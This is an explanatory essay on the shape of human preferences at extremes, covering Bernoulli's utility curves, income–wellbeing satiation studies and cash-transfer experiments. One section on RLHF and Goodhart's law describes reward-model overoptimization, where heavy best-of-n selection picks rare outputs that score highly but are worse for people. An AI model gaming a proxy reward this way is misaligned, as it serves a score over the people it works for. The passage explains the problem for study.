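# What research on wellbeing and choice shows about human preferences at extremes, and what it means for AI systems that optimize proxies

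## What is the shape of a preference, and why do its extremes matter?

The first helpings of a meal bring a hungry person a lot of pleasure, and later ones bring less. If the person keeps eating past fullness, the pleasure normally drops to zero or turns into displeasure, as Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin noted in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). The benefits of money, free time and medicine may change with quantity in different ways, which economists, psychologists and philosophers have long tried to describe. Most of their measurements come from ordinary conditions, such as common incomes, modest bets and everyday amounts of food and leisure. They know much less about very large amounts of anything, good or bad. This gap has begun to matter because developers train AI systems on records of ordinary human choices and then have those systems search for whatever scores highest, which may be nothing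 like the choices in the records.

The idea that more of a good eventually stops helping is old. In *Politics*, Aristotle held that too much of any useful possession must "either do harm, or at any rate be of no use" to its owner. He made an exception for goods of the soul, such as courage and justice, where he thought more was always better.

### Utility and its five shapes

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person ranks higher. Marginal utility is the change in that number when the person gets one more unit of a good.

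A ranking alone does not show how marginal utility behaves. If we know only the order in which a person ranks three options, the numbers 1, 2, 3 represent that order as well as 1, 2, 1,000 do. A ranking can reveal a peak, since beyond it the person prefers less to more, but it cannot distinguish steady gains from shrinking ones. That requires a scale on which the distances between numbers are meaningful, and the usual way to measure those distances is with lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1. If the person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is assigned 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as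 on a thermometer, and the method provides no way to compare one person's numbers with another's.

Once distances between utilities are meaningful, we can describe the shape of *u(x)*, the utility of an amount *x* of a good. Five shapes cover most of the possibilities.

With a **linear** preference, *u(x) = x*, every unit adds as much as the one before. Early writers on probability priced gambles this way. Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), first printed in Latin in 1738, objected with the example of a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with even odds of paying nothing or 20,000 ducats. The average prize is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the man would be wise to sell the ticket for 9,000, and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price.

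Bernoulli proposed that the value of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already has. Marginal utility is then 1/*x*, and the utility curve is **logarithmic**, *u(x) = log x*. Going from 1,000 ducats to 2,000 adds as much utility as going from a million to two million. Each further unit adds less than the last, which economists call diminishing returns, but utility keeps rising without limit as wealth grows. It also falls without limit as wealth shrinks towards nothing, and Bernoulli concluded that a man who stakes his entire fortune "acts like a simpleton", whatever the prize.

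A **bounded** utility function never exceeds some finite level. One example is *u(x) = min(x, c)*, where utility rises with the amount *x* until *x* reaches the satiation point *c*, then stays constant. Other bounded functions approach their ceiling without reaching it, so more is always a little better.

With a **single-peaked** preference, such as *u(x) = −(x − m)²*, the best amount is *m*, and both less and more are worse. *Single-peaked functions and the theory of preference* (Coombs and Avrunin, 1977) lists preference, pleasure and aesthetic appreciation among the things that often behave like this. Ordinary trade-offs can produce a peak. If a benefit grows logarithmically and a drawback grows linearly, the benefit minus the drawback rises and then falls.

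In a **threshold** preference, utility *u(x)* is 0 below some level *t* and 1 from *t* upwards. Bernoulli's example is a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. The extra 2,000 is worth more to him than to a poorer man who is free. Bernoulli set such cases aside as exceedingly rare, but gave no evidence for this.

The differences between these curves matter most clearly when the stakes are very large. Bernoulli's paper grew out of a puzzle about such stakes, posed by his cousin Nicolas and later called the St. Petersburg paradox. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, doubling each time. Each possible ending adds half a ducat to the average payout, and there are infinitely many endings, so the game has infinite value on the linear curve, yet nobody would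 pay even a moderately high price to play it.

The game is worth about six ducats to someone who owns a thousand, according to Bernoulli's logarithmic curve. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, had reached a different answer in a letter of 1728. He assumed that any prize above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) ducats would please him no more than that amount, which made the game worth 13 ducats.

Cramer's curve and the straight line are identical for every prize up to 16,777,216 ducats, and a larger prize turns up about once in 34 million games. Yet the game is worth 13 ducats under Cramer's curve and an infinite amount under the straight line. No record of Paul's everyday bets could show which of the two described his preferences. Small bets also reveal little about whether a person's curve is logarithmic, because, as Bernoulli pointed out, his logarithmic curve is almost straight when the possible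 gain is tiny compared with the person's fortune.

The logarithm doesn't fully resolve the puzzle, because if the prizes grow fast enough that their logarithms double at each toss, the game becomes infinitely valuable again. According to the HET Website, a history of economic thought, the mathematician Karl Menger concluded that utility must have an upper bound. His argument rests on what seems a sensible price for a gamble, not on a measurement of anyone's satisfaction.

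### Choices, feelings and judgements

The curves above leave open what the vertical axis stands for. Researchers put three different things there. One is choice: what people buy, what they bet on, what they give up to get something else. Another is how people feel at a given moment. The OECD (2025), the club of mostly rich countries whose guidelines many statistical offices follow, calls this affect. The last is a person's considered judgement of their life, or of some part of it, which the OECD calls life evaluation. Survey designers often get at it by asking how satisfied people are with their lives overall. (The OECD adds a further component, eudaimonia, the sense that what one does is worthwhile.)

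People's choices, their feelings from moment to moment, and their ratings of their lives can differ. Someone might choose a bigger house with a longer commute, feel worse every morning in traffic, and still rate their life more highly than before. A curve based on one kind of data may therefore not match a curve based on another, and the long dispute over whether wellbeing stops rising with income is partly due to studies using different kinds.

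Kahneman and colleagues gave the main contrast its standard terms, decision utility and experienced utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through, which is roughly what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. They illustrate the difference with a patient who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Every morning he has forgotten the shock, so the toasters have equal decision utility for him even though using the faulty one gives him lower experienced utility.

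Economists had two standard reasons for ignoring experienced utility. They argued that nobody can observe another person's feelings, and that a rational person who cares about feelings will already have chosen what feels best. Kahneman and colleagues answered the first argument by pointing out that people's reports of pleasure and pain vary with the stimulus in orderly ways that are similar from person to person, much as reports of loudness do. They answered the second by arguing that even people with normal memories can choose badly, because they judge a past episode mostly by its most intense moment and its end, give little weight to how long it lasted, and then choose by that memory.

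They held that experienced utility is the right standard only where a separate value judgement makes it so, and they did not claim that pleasure and pain are all that matters. True value, meaning how good an outcome really is for the people concerned, is therefore distinct from choices, moods and life ratings, though all three are evidence about it.

### Proxies and the pressure on them

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for true value, such as income, a star rating or the number of minutes someone spends watching videos. Many designers of recommender systems assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues observed in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024).

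An AI developer can also have a machine learn the proxy. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies used to turn raw language models into helpful assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can answer questions. Second, the developer collects human preferences between possible answers and uses them to train a reward model to score answers as people would. Third, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

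The reward model needs some assumption about how choices relate to value. The common one, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace through much of the field, is that people choose the better option more often but not always, with a probability that grows exponentially with its utility. For two answers A and B with scores *r*, and with the scale of the scores set suitably, it comes to:

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

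Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring option an 88% chance, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%. Beyond that, choices are so lopsided that it is hard to distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 50 with a dataset of realistic size. The formula sets no upper limit on scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more fundamentally that human departures from ideal choice are systematic and do not behave like random noise around a fixed utility. They add that people often construct their preferences from reasons and values when they face a choice.

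Lambert calls the resulting reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Its flaws matter more under greater optimization pressure, which is how strongly a person or system selects or changes outcomes to score highly on a proxy. Picking the best of ten thousand answers applies far more pressure than picking the better of two. *Categorizing variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) ties the size of the problem directly to the power of the optimization.

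*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a toy case. A system can give three outputs. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each, and have true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of only 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that the reward model scores highly. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively. On ordinary output the proxy looks excellent, with a correlation with acceptability of about 0.88. Suppose the system instead draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. The averages are as follows.

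| Outputs drawn | Average reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

A little optimization pressure helps. With a lot of it, the draws nearly always include the rare bad output, which is selected because it has the highest reward, and people end up worse off than with no optimization at all. The reward never falls as the pressure increases, so someone watching only the reward would see no warning. The numbers in this example are invented, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the same pattern in language models, where the learned reward can keep climbing while people's actual preference for the outputs levels off or declines.

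The general name for this is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It says that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target. Goodhart's 1975 version was about statistical regularities that collapse when someone uses them for control. One cause is noise. *New paper* (2018), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of height in basketball. Height helps, but a team that recruits purely on height gets very tall people who are less good at the game than their height suggests. A statistician can often predict and correct for this shortfall. The other cause that matters here is harder to foresee. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it extremal Goodhart. Optimization pushes outcomes outside the range where the proxy and the goal went together, and things may behave quite differently there.

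None of this makes failure certain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes Goodhart's law as a warning rather than a theorem about every reward model. A proxy can hold up well if the human comparisons cover the kind of output that the optimized system will produce, but often they don't. The data come from the ordinary range, the conditions in which researchers or companies collected people's choices and reports, while strong optimization tends to push a system outside that range.

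It therefore matters how true value changes at extremes, and whether research on wellbeing and choice can tell us. Imagine a system that could supply a thousand times more of some good than anyone in its data ever had, but only by sacrificing other things. If value is linear, almost any sacrifice might be worthwhile. If it is logarithmic, each doubling adds the same value, so the thousandfold increase adds about ten times as much as one doubling, which may or may not justify the sacrifice. If value levelled off long before that point, the sacrifice gains nothing, and if value peaked, the extra supply is itself harmful. If there is a threshold, the result depends on which side of it people already are. People may also have no settled preference about a thousandfold increase in anything, which would leave no curve to describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that a person must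 be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, even though everyone understands those outcomes.

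## Does wellbeing stop rising with income?

Researchers have studied how wellbeing changes with income more closely than they have for almost any other good. Survey companies have asked millions of people, with incomes from almost nothing to several hundred thousand dollars a year, what they earn and how they feel. From these data, some researchers found a satiation point, an income above which wellbeing stops rising, while others found that wellbeing kept rising as far up as they could measure. Much of the disagreement came from how the surveys asked about feelings.

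### The $75,000 plateau

The best-known satiation point comes from *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010). Kahneman and Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup telephone survey in the United States from 2008 and 2009. Interviewers asked yes-or-no questions about whether people had felt happiness, enjoyment, worry, sadness or stress during a lot of the previous day, and whether they had smiled or laughed a lot. They also asked people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

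Feelings generally improved from one income group to the next, but people with household incomes of $90,000 to $120,000 gave almost the same answers as people above $120,000, even though each group had more than 40,000 members. Kahneman and Deaton reasoned that the whole of the second-highest group must already be on the flat part of the curve, so the flattening had to start in the group below, which ran from $60,000 to $90,000. The widely cited $75,000 figure is the midpoint of that group. Life evaluation kept rising, with the average ladder score increasing by 0.23 from the third-highest group to the second-highest and by another 0.23 from the second-highest to the top.

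Kahneman and Deaton suggested that, above the plateau, more money no longer helps people do what matters most to their emotional wellbeing, such as seeing people they like and avoiding pain. Below it, a lack of money made other troubles worse. Among people with household incomes under $1,000 a month, 70% of those with a headache reported worry and sadness, compared with 38% of those without one. Among people with at least $3,000 a month, the figures were 38% and 19%.

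They also warned that they had compared people at different incomes and had not followed anyone through a pay rise. Most research on this question has the same limitation. Studies of lottery winners and cash gifts come closer to showing how money affects wellbeing.

### Satiation points around the world

In *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world*, Jebb, Tay and colleagues (2018) used Gallup's international survey of about 1.7 million people to look for the income above which wellbeing stops rising. Worldwide, they estimated it at $60,000 for positive feelings, $75,000 for negative feelings and $95,000 for life evaluation. Unlike Kahneman and Deaton, they found that people's judgements of their lives also stop improving.

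They converted incomes to US purchasing power and divided each household's income by the square root of its number of members. The $95,000 therefore applies to someone living alone, and a household of four would reach the same point at $190,000. But Gallup's own summary, Ray's *Being Too Rich Can Hurt Your Chances at Happiness*, gives $95,000 simply as household income.

The satiation points for life evaluation varied a lot by region:

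| Region | Satiation point | Respondents above it | Ladder score at that point | Average score above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | $95,000 | 12,800 (1.1%) | 7.58 | 7.40 |
| Northern America | $105,000 | 1,828 (10.0%) | 7.98 | 7.79 |
| Western Europe and Scandinavia | $100,000 | 4,465 (2.5%) | 7.75 | 7.59 |
| Australia and New Zealand | $125,000 | 267 (1.9%) | 8.10 | 8.01 |
| East Asia | $110,000 | 964 (1.3%) | 7.04 | 6.61 |
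| Latin America and the Caribbean | $35,000 | 1,486 (1.1%) | 7.57 | 7.41 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $40,000 | 686 (0.3%) | 6.04 | 6.06 |

Wellbeing tends to stop rising at a higher income in richer regions. The income figures are already adjusted for differences in prices, so if money stopped helping once it had paid for basic needs, we'd expect these satiation points to be closer together. Jebb and colleagues concluded that money also improves wellbeing by satisfying material desires, which grow.

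In some regions, most clearly East Asia, people above the satiation point rated their lives lower than people at it. That would make the preference single-peaked. According to Ray, the researchers suspected that the cause was the longer hours and heavier responsibilities of well-paid work, not the money.

I would not rely heavily on any of these points, though, because so few people in the survey had incomes above them.

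Fitting the curves also took a good deal of judgement. Jebb and colleagues used splines, flexible curves made of pieces joined at chosen incomes. When a curve seemed to fit noise, they refitted it with fewer joins. For negative feelings in Western Europe, this lowered the satiation point from $95,000 to $50,000. Kudrna and Kushlev (2022) pointed out in *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* that other researchers drew a smoothed curve through the same Gallup data and found no satiation or decline in life evaluation. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* likewise found that extra income contributes less to life evaluation as income rises, but the contribution stays positive.

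### Asking people how they feel right now

Matthew Killingsworth used a different method in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021). He used a smartphone app to ask people at random moments of the day, "How do you feel right now?" They answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". The paper reports on 1,725,994 answers from 33,391 employed adults in the United States.

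He found no plateau. Average happiness rose by the same amount each time income was multiplied by the same factor, so the gap in happiness between households on $20,000 and $60,000 was about as large as between those on $60,000 and $180,000. The slope against log income was almost identical below $80,000 (0.109) and above it (0.110). Bernoulli proposed the same logarithmic curve for choices between gambles, but here it describes reported feelings. Life satisfaction followed the same pattern and was more strongly linked to income.

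Killingsworth suspected that the yes/no questions had produced the earlier plateaus. Someone who says yes to "happiness" cannot report being any happier. In the studies that found a plateau, more than 70% of the poorest group's answers were at the top of the scale for positive feelings, and the share was well above 80% at higher incomes. In Killingsworth's phone data, only 5.5% of answers were at the top of the scale.

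He also looked at what might connect income with happiness. People's sense of control over their lives statistically accounted for 74% of the link, and trouble paying bills for 38% (the two overlap). Richer people felt more short of time, which slightly weakened the link. Happiness also rose with income more than four times as steeply for people one standard deviation above average in how important they considered money as for people one standard deviation below.

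Killingsworth's participants were all employed, working-age volunteers, so they were not a representative sample of Americans, although their incomes were distributed much like those in the US census. Only 1.2% had household incomes above $500,000. He put them all in one group and plotted it at $625,000, so the straight line has little support beyond that point.

### The joint reanalysis

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why their results differed, in what researchers call an adversarial collaboration. The psychologist Barbara Mellers joined them as a neutral third party. Deaton did not take part. The three published their findings in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023).

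They accepted that the phone reports were the better measure of feelings, so average happiness really did rise steadily with the logarithm of income. But they also thought the Gallup plateau was too well supported to be an accident, and that some trace of it should appear in the phone data. They guessed that it would appear among unhappy people.

They later acknowledged that the reasoning behind this guess was flawed, but the guess turned out to be right. Their eventual explanation was a ceiling effect in the Gallup questions. At high incomes, people gave 89% of the possible "happy" answers and 81% of the possible "not worried or sad" ones. With scores so close to the maximum, the questions could not separate fairly happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth and colleagues compared the questions to a memory test that nearly every healthy adult passes, which can measure how severe someone's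 dementia is but can't rank healthy people by intelligence. In the same way, the Gallup questions mostly measured unhappiness. Kahneman and Deaton had found that unhappiness stops falling at around $75,000, and had described this as happiness ceasing to rise.

To test the guess, they split the phone data at $100,000, because the plateau in Kahneman and Deaton's data was at or below $90,000, or about $97,000 after inflation. Within each income group, they ranked people from least to most happy. They could then compare, say, the 15th percentile at one income with the 15th percentile at another, and fit separate slopes below and above $100,000. The slopes for the less happy part of the population were as follows.

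| Position in the happiness ranking | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 10th | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 30th | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope of wellbeing against income is more than 80% smaller above $100,000 than below it, and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the 30th percentile, the slopes above and below $100,000 are nearly equal. Wellbeing therefore plateaus only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people.

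Killingsworth and colleagues unexpectedly found that among the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. The evidence for this acceleration is weaker than for the plateau. The acceleration was statistically significant at the 85th percentile (p = 0.023) but not at the 70th (p = 0.075). When everyone is averaged together, the flattening among the least happy and the steepening among the happiest roughly cancel, which helps produce the straight line that Killingsworth had first reported.

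The people at the 15th percentile of happiness on $40,000 are different from those at the 15th percentile on $200,000, so the flat slope doesn't prove that an unhappy person would gain nothing from a raise. Killingsworth and colleagues suggested that money does little to relieve the miseries that remain at high incomes, such as bereavement or clinical depression, but they had no data on the causes. Still, a curve for the average person can clearly describe the unhappiest people poorly.

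### How much a doubling of income is worth

Both sides were arguing about a small effect. In the phone data, the correlation between average happiness and the logarithm of income was 0.09, so income accounts for less than 1% of the variation in happiness between people. The median person with a household income of $250,000 scored about five points higher on a 100-point scale than the median person with a household income of $15,000. Other circumstances also have small effects. In the Gallup data, a roughly fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache.

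The five-point gap allows a rough calculation of what each doubling is worth. An income of $250,000 is 16.7 times $15,000, or just over four doublings. Five points spread over four doublings comes to about 1.2 points each:

5 / log₂(250,000 / 15,000) ≈ 5 / 4.06 ≈ 1.2

A person with an income of $250,000 would need to multiply it by 16.7 again, to about $4.2 million, to gain another five points. The next table assumes that the same line continues that far.

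| Household income | Happiness compared with $15,000 | Gain from an extra $1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 0 | 0.11 points |
| $60,000 | +2.5 points | 0.03 points |
| $250,000 | +5 points | 0.007 points |
| $4.2 million | +10 points | 0.0004 points |

The middle column keeps rising with income, with no plateau. The gain from an extra $1,000, shown in the right-hand column, shrinks in proportion to income, so it is about 270 times smaller for the household on $4.2 million than for the one on $15,000. The last row is well outside the range of the phone data, and the trend may not extend that far.

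Wellbeing can keep rising with income while each extra dollar adds less. People easily mistake one of these facts for a denial of the other, partly because of how researchers draw their graphs. On an axis marked in equal steps of dollars, a logarithmic curve looks as if it levels off. Kahneman and Deaton complained that earlier writers had read such graphs as proof that money stops mattering. On an axis where each step doubles income, the same data form a straight line, and a careless reader may think that returns don't diminish.

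According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Income Inequality in America Is Hurting Collective Happiness*, Killingsworth estimated in later work from October 2024 that a given sum spent on raises would produce 100 times more happiness among people earning $40,000 than among people earning $4 million. He also argued that individuals see no diminishing benefit as they get richer, because their incomes tend to grow by larger and larger amounts. That holds only for someone whose income keeps growing by a constant percentage. Anyone who has to give up something fixed for each extra dollar, such as an hour with their children, gains less happiness from the same sacrifice as they get richer.

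Some data don't show even this small slope. Kudrna and Kushlev used time diaries from 33,976 people in the United States and 6,766 in Germany, who described the previous day and rated how happy they had felt during three randomly chosen activities. Overall, they found no relationship between income and happiness. When they divided the Americans into 16 income groups, people on $35,000 to $40,000 were happier than people on $150,000 or more by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 6. This is weak evidence, because with 16 groups, one is likely to stand out by chance. The lack of an overall relationship is harder to dismiss, because the surveys were designed to be nationally representative and the seven-point scale leaves more room at the top than a yes/no question. A five-point gap on Killingsworth's scale would be 0.3 points on theirs, which should be detectable in a sample of 34,000. The results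 could differ because the diaries relied on memory, or because they included people without jobs, whereas Killingsworth's volunteers all had jobs and reported their feelings on the spot.

### The very rich

Hardly any surveys include enough rich people to show whether wellbeing keeps rising at very high incomes. In *Money and Happiness: Extended Evidence Against Satiation* (2024), Killingsworth compared his own participants with two wealthy groups from older studies, one of millionaires from many countries and one from the Forbes list of the richest Americans. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that his low-income participants averaged just above 4 out of 7 on life satisfaction, while the wealthy groups averaged close to 6. The difference in life satisfaction between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times the difference between middle-income and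 low-income people.

These results make a satiation point around $75,000 or $100,000 look unlikely for life satisfaction, but they are weaker evidence about the exact shape of the curve. The groups answered similar questions in separate surveys, conducted years apart with different recruitment methods, and any of these differences could shift the averages. Neither wealthy group reported its feelings from moment to moment. The comparison is also correlational, so higher income may make people more satisfied, satisfied people may earn more, or something else may cause both.

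The older studies found much smaller differences when they compared people within a single survey. For *Happiness of the Very Wealthy* (1985), Diener, Horwitz and Emmons wrote to 100 people on the Forbes list and 100 others from the same areas. The 49 wealthy people who replied were only modestly happier than the 62 who replied from the comparison group. About half of the wealthy people did not reply, so their happiness is unknown.

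The other group is probably from *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018). CBS News gave the millionaires' wealth as $3 million to $7.9 million, which is the median band in the paper's first survey. Among the 2,129 millionaires in that survey, from 17 countries, average life satisfaction ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 out of 7 across the wealth bands. People with $3 million to $7.9 million were no more satisfied than people with $1.5 million to $2.9 million. Those with $8 million to $14.9 million were slightly more satisfied, and the result for those with $15 million or more was borderline. In a second survey of 2,026 millionaires, only those with at least $10 million were happier than those with $1 million to $1.9 million, and the difference was again small.

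Satisfaction was less clearly related to income than to wealth. In the first survey, people earning over $1 million a year were a little less satisfied than those earning under $50,000, though many in the lower-income group presumably lived well on their assets. In the second survey, which asked about household income, there was no difference. Donnelly and colleagues also found that millionaires who had earned their money were slightly happier than those who had inherited or married into it.

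They asked the second group how much more wealth it would take to raise their happiness by one point out of ten. The most common answer, from 37%, was that no increase would change it. Another 22% said they would need to double their wealth. The most common answer for reaching a perfect 10 was ten times as much wealth. The answers were about the same at every level of wealth, so the richest respondents did not seem to think they were any closer to having enough.

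### More money, but not a better day at work

People usually have to work for a higher income, and the work affects how they feel. Killingsworth's November 2025 analysis of more than 1.8 million phone reports from nearly 30,000 employed Americans separated time at work from the rest of life. Outside work, happiness rose steadily with income. At work, most people's happiness was flat or slightly lower at higher pay, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *More Money Makes People Happier but Not at Work*. The exception was people earning $200,000 to $600,000, about the top 3% of the sample, who were the happiest at work. Killingsworth thinks the control that comes with senior positions may explain this.

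He offered two reasons for the general pattern. People can use money to improve their evenings but not to get a nicer boss, and better-paid jobs may bring stress and responsibility that cancel out their advantages. There is some evidence for the second reason. Income earned by other household members was associated with greater happiness both at work and outside it, presumably because the person got the money without the added stress and responsibility.

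The income curve therefore reflects both money and whatever people usually do to earn it. Wellbeing might rise more steeply if people received the same money without the job. Higher earners also tend to work longer hours, which leaves them less time away from work, when their money seems to help.

### Countries over time

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that the US economy had grown a great deal without any clear rise in average wellbeing. This is puzzling if richer people are happier than poorer ones at any given time, and it became known as the Easterlin paradox. One common explanation is that people judge their income against their neighbours' incomes, so nobody gets happier when everyone's income rises together. Another is that people get used to what they have.

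Most later studies have contradicted Easterlin's findings, according to a review in *Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026). Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income among individuals, between countries and over time, with no satiation point. Veenhoven and Vergunst collected 1,531 observations from 67 countries, covering 10 to 40 years, and found that happiness tended to rise with economic growth. But Easterlin and O'Connor followed ten European countries from the early 1980s to 2018 and found that happiness had no significant long-run link with growth and that the generosity of the welfare state explained the trends better. Bartolini and Sarracino found a link over short periods that faded over longer ones, which suggests that booms and recessions account for some of the positive results.

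The logarithmic curve explains part of the paradox. An extra $20,000 doubles the income of someone earning $20,000 and, at the rate found in the phone data, raises their happiness by about 1.2 points out of 100. The same $20,000 raises a $200,000 income by 10% and adds less than 0.2 points. National income grows by the same amount in both cases. Killingsworth has argued that recent American growth looked more like the second case, since the highest earners gained the most. Even if everyone's income doubled, average happiness would rise by only about 1.2 points, which would be easy to miss in decades of survey data.

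In July 2026, Fors Connolly and colleagues added evidence from four rounds of the European Social Survey between 2006 and 2023, covering 177,948 people in 33 countries. Earlier international studies had mostly found that national income predicts life satisfaction but is only weakly related to feelings. Many of those studies used Gallup's yes/no questions, and Fors Connolly's team suspected the same measurement problem as in the American dispute. The European survey asked how often in the past week people had felt happy, enjoyed life, felt sad or felt depressed, on a four-point scale from almost never to almost always.

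With these questions, feelings did rise with national income. A country with twice the income per person of another scored about 0.6 points higher on feelings and 0.9 points higher on life satisfaction, on 0-to-10 scales. A percentage change in a country's income over time had about the same effect as an equal percentage difference between countries. Within countries, the gains in feelings showed some sign of levelling off, shrinking even on a logarithmic scale. In Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, wellbeing and national income were unrelated or moved in opposite directions. The data can't settle Easterlin's claim about the long run, because they cover only four rounds over 17 years that included a financial crisis and a pandemic.

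On a 100-point scale, the difference between countries of 0.6 points out of 10 becomes 6 points per doubling of income, about five times the 1.2 points for individual Americans. The ratio is only rough because the two surveys used different questions. Richer countries also differ from poorer ones in ways that a rise in one person's income doesn't change, such as how much people trust one another. When Fors Connolly and colleagues accounted for trust, the link between national income and wellbeing became weaker, particularly in comparisons between countries.

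Some people with hardly any money also report high wellbeing. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* surveyed 2,966 people at 19 sites, most with estimated incomes below $1,000 per person a year. Their life satisfaction averaged 6.8 out of 10, and four sites averaged above 8. Americans in Kahneman and Deaton's data averaged 6.76 on the ladder. The questions were not identical, and people in different cultures may use the numbers differently. But if the scores are roughly comparable, income is a poor guide to wellbeing in places where people get much of what they value without paying for it.

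## Do gains and losses in wellbeing last?

Experimenters have tested whether money itself improves wellbeing, and for how long, by giving it to randomly chosen people and comparing them over time with similar people who got none. Some payments raised wellbeing for years, others raised it for only a few months, and one set seems to have left people feeling slightly worse.

### Experiments with cash

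Dwyer and Dunn (2022), in *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness*, studied 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from anonymous donors. Recipients had to spend the money within three months, according to Bendix's news report *Small study suggests money can buy happiness*, and a control group of 100 people got nothing. The recipients became happier than the control group, and the difference lasted at least six months. Recipients in lower-income countries gained three times as much happiness as those in higher-income ones. Within a country, recipients earning $10,000 a year gained about twice as much as those earning $100,000, as Pinker reported in *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?*.

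Dwyer and Dunn detected no gain among households with incomes above $123,000. That figure is probably the income at which the effect became too small for a study of 300 people to detect, rather than a satiation point. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, noted that the gain shrank in a straight line as the logarithm of income rose. If such a line falls by half between $10,000 and $100,000, it reaches zero at about $1 million.

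The gain also shrank more slowly as income rose than the logarithmic income curve implies. A gift of $10,000 doubles one year's income for someone on $10,000 but adds only a tenth for someone on $100,000, so on that curve the poorer person should gain about seven times as much wellbeing. The observed gain was about twice as large. However, the sample was small, and the curve describes people's usual incomes, which may affect them differently from a single gift.

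A larger experiment in the United States found no benefit. In *How Effective Is (More) Money?*, Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 5,243 low-income Americans to receive $2,000, $500 or nothing, and surveyed them one, six and fifteen weeks after the payment. The median household income was about $1,000 a month, and 81% of participants reported having less than $100 in savings. Experts and members of the public had predicted average improvements of 0.16 to 0.65 standard deviations. (A gain of one standard deviation would typically move a person from the middle of a group to above 84% of it.) Instead, recipients scored lower than the control group on psychological wellbeing, by 0.11 standard deviations with $500 and 0.13 with $2,000.

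Some of that decline may be an artefact of who answered the surveys. Only 80% of the control group answered any follow-up survey, compared with 88% to 90% of the recipients. If the people in the control group who didn't respond were doing especially badly, the comparison makes the money look worse than it was. But even under extreme assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the data rule out a psychological gain of more than 0.16 standard deviations from the $2,000.

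Jaroszewicz and colleagues think the money made people more aware of what they still couldn't afford. Recipients spent much of it within two weeks, mainly on bills and other necessities. When asked how much more money they needed for the next month, people who had received $2,000 named a figure $192 higher than the control group did. The researchers tested this explanation only after seeing the results. If this explanation is right, the recipients never felt a benefit that they could then get used to.

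*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the OpenResearch study, in which 1,000 low-income American adults received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 received $50 a month. In the first year, the larger payments reduced mental distress and lowered stress by almost a tenth of a standard deviation. By the second year, both improvements had disappeared. Over the whole study, the researchers could rule out an average improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations.

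Recipients' ability to afford food followed the same course, with a large improvement in the first year that later faded. This suggests that people didn't simply get used to the money, since getting used to an income doesn't make it buy less food. Miller and colleagues suggest that recipients had taken on higher rents and debt payments that they then struggled to keep up. An OpenResearch spokesperson also pointed to inflation and the end of pandemic aid, according to Basic Income Today's *How much is $1,000 a month worth?*. The control group faced those pressures too, but inflation also reduced what the $1,000 could buy.

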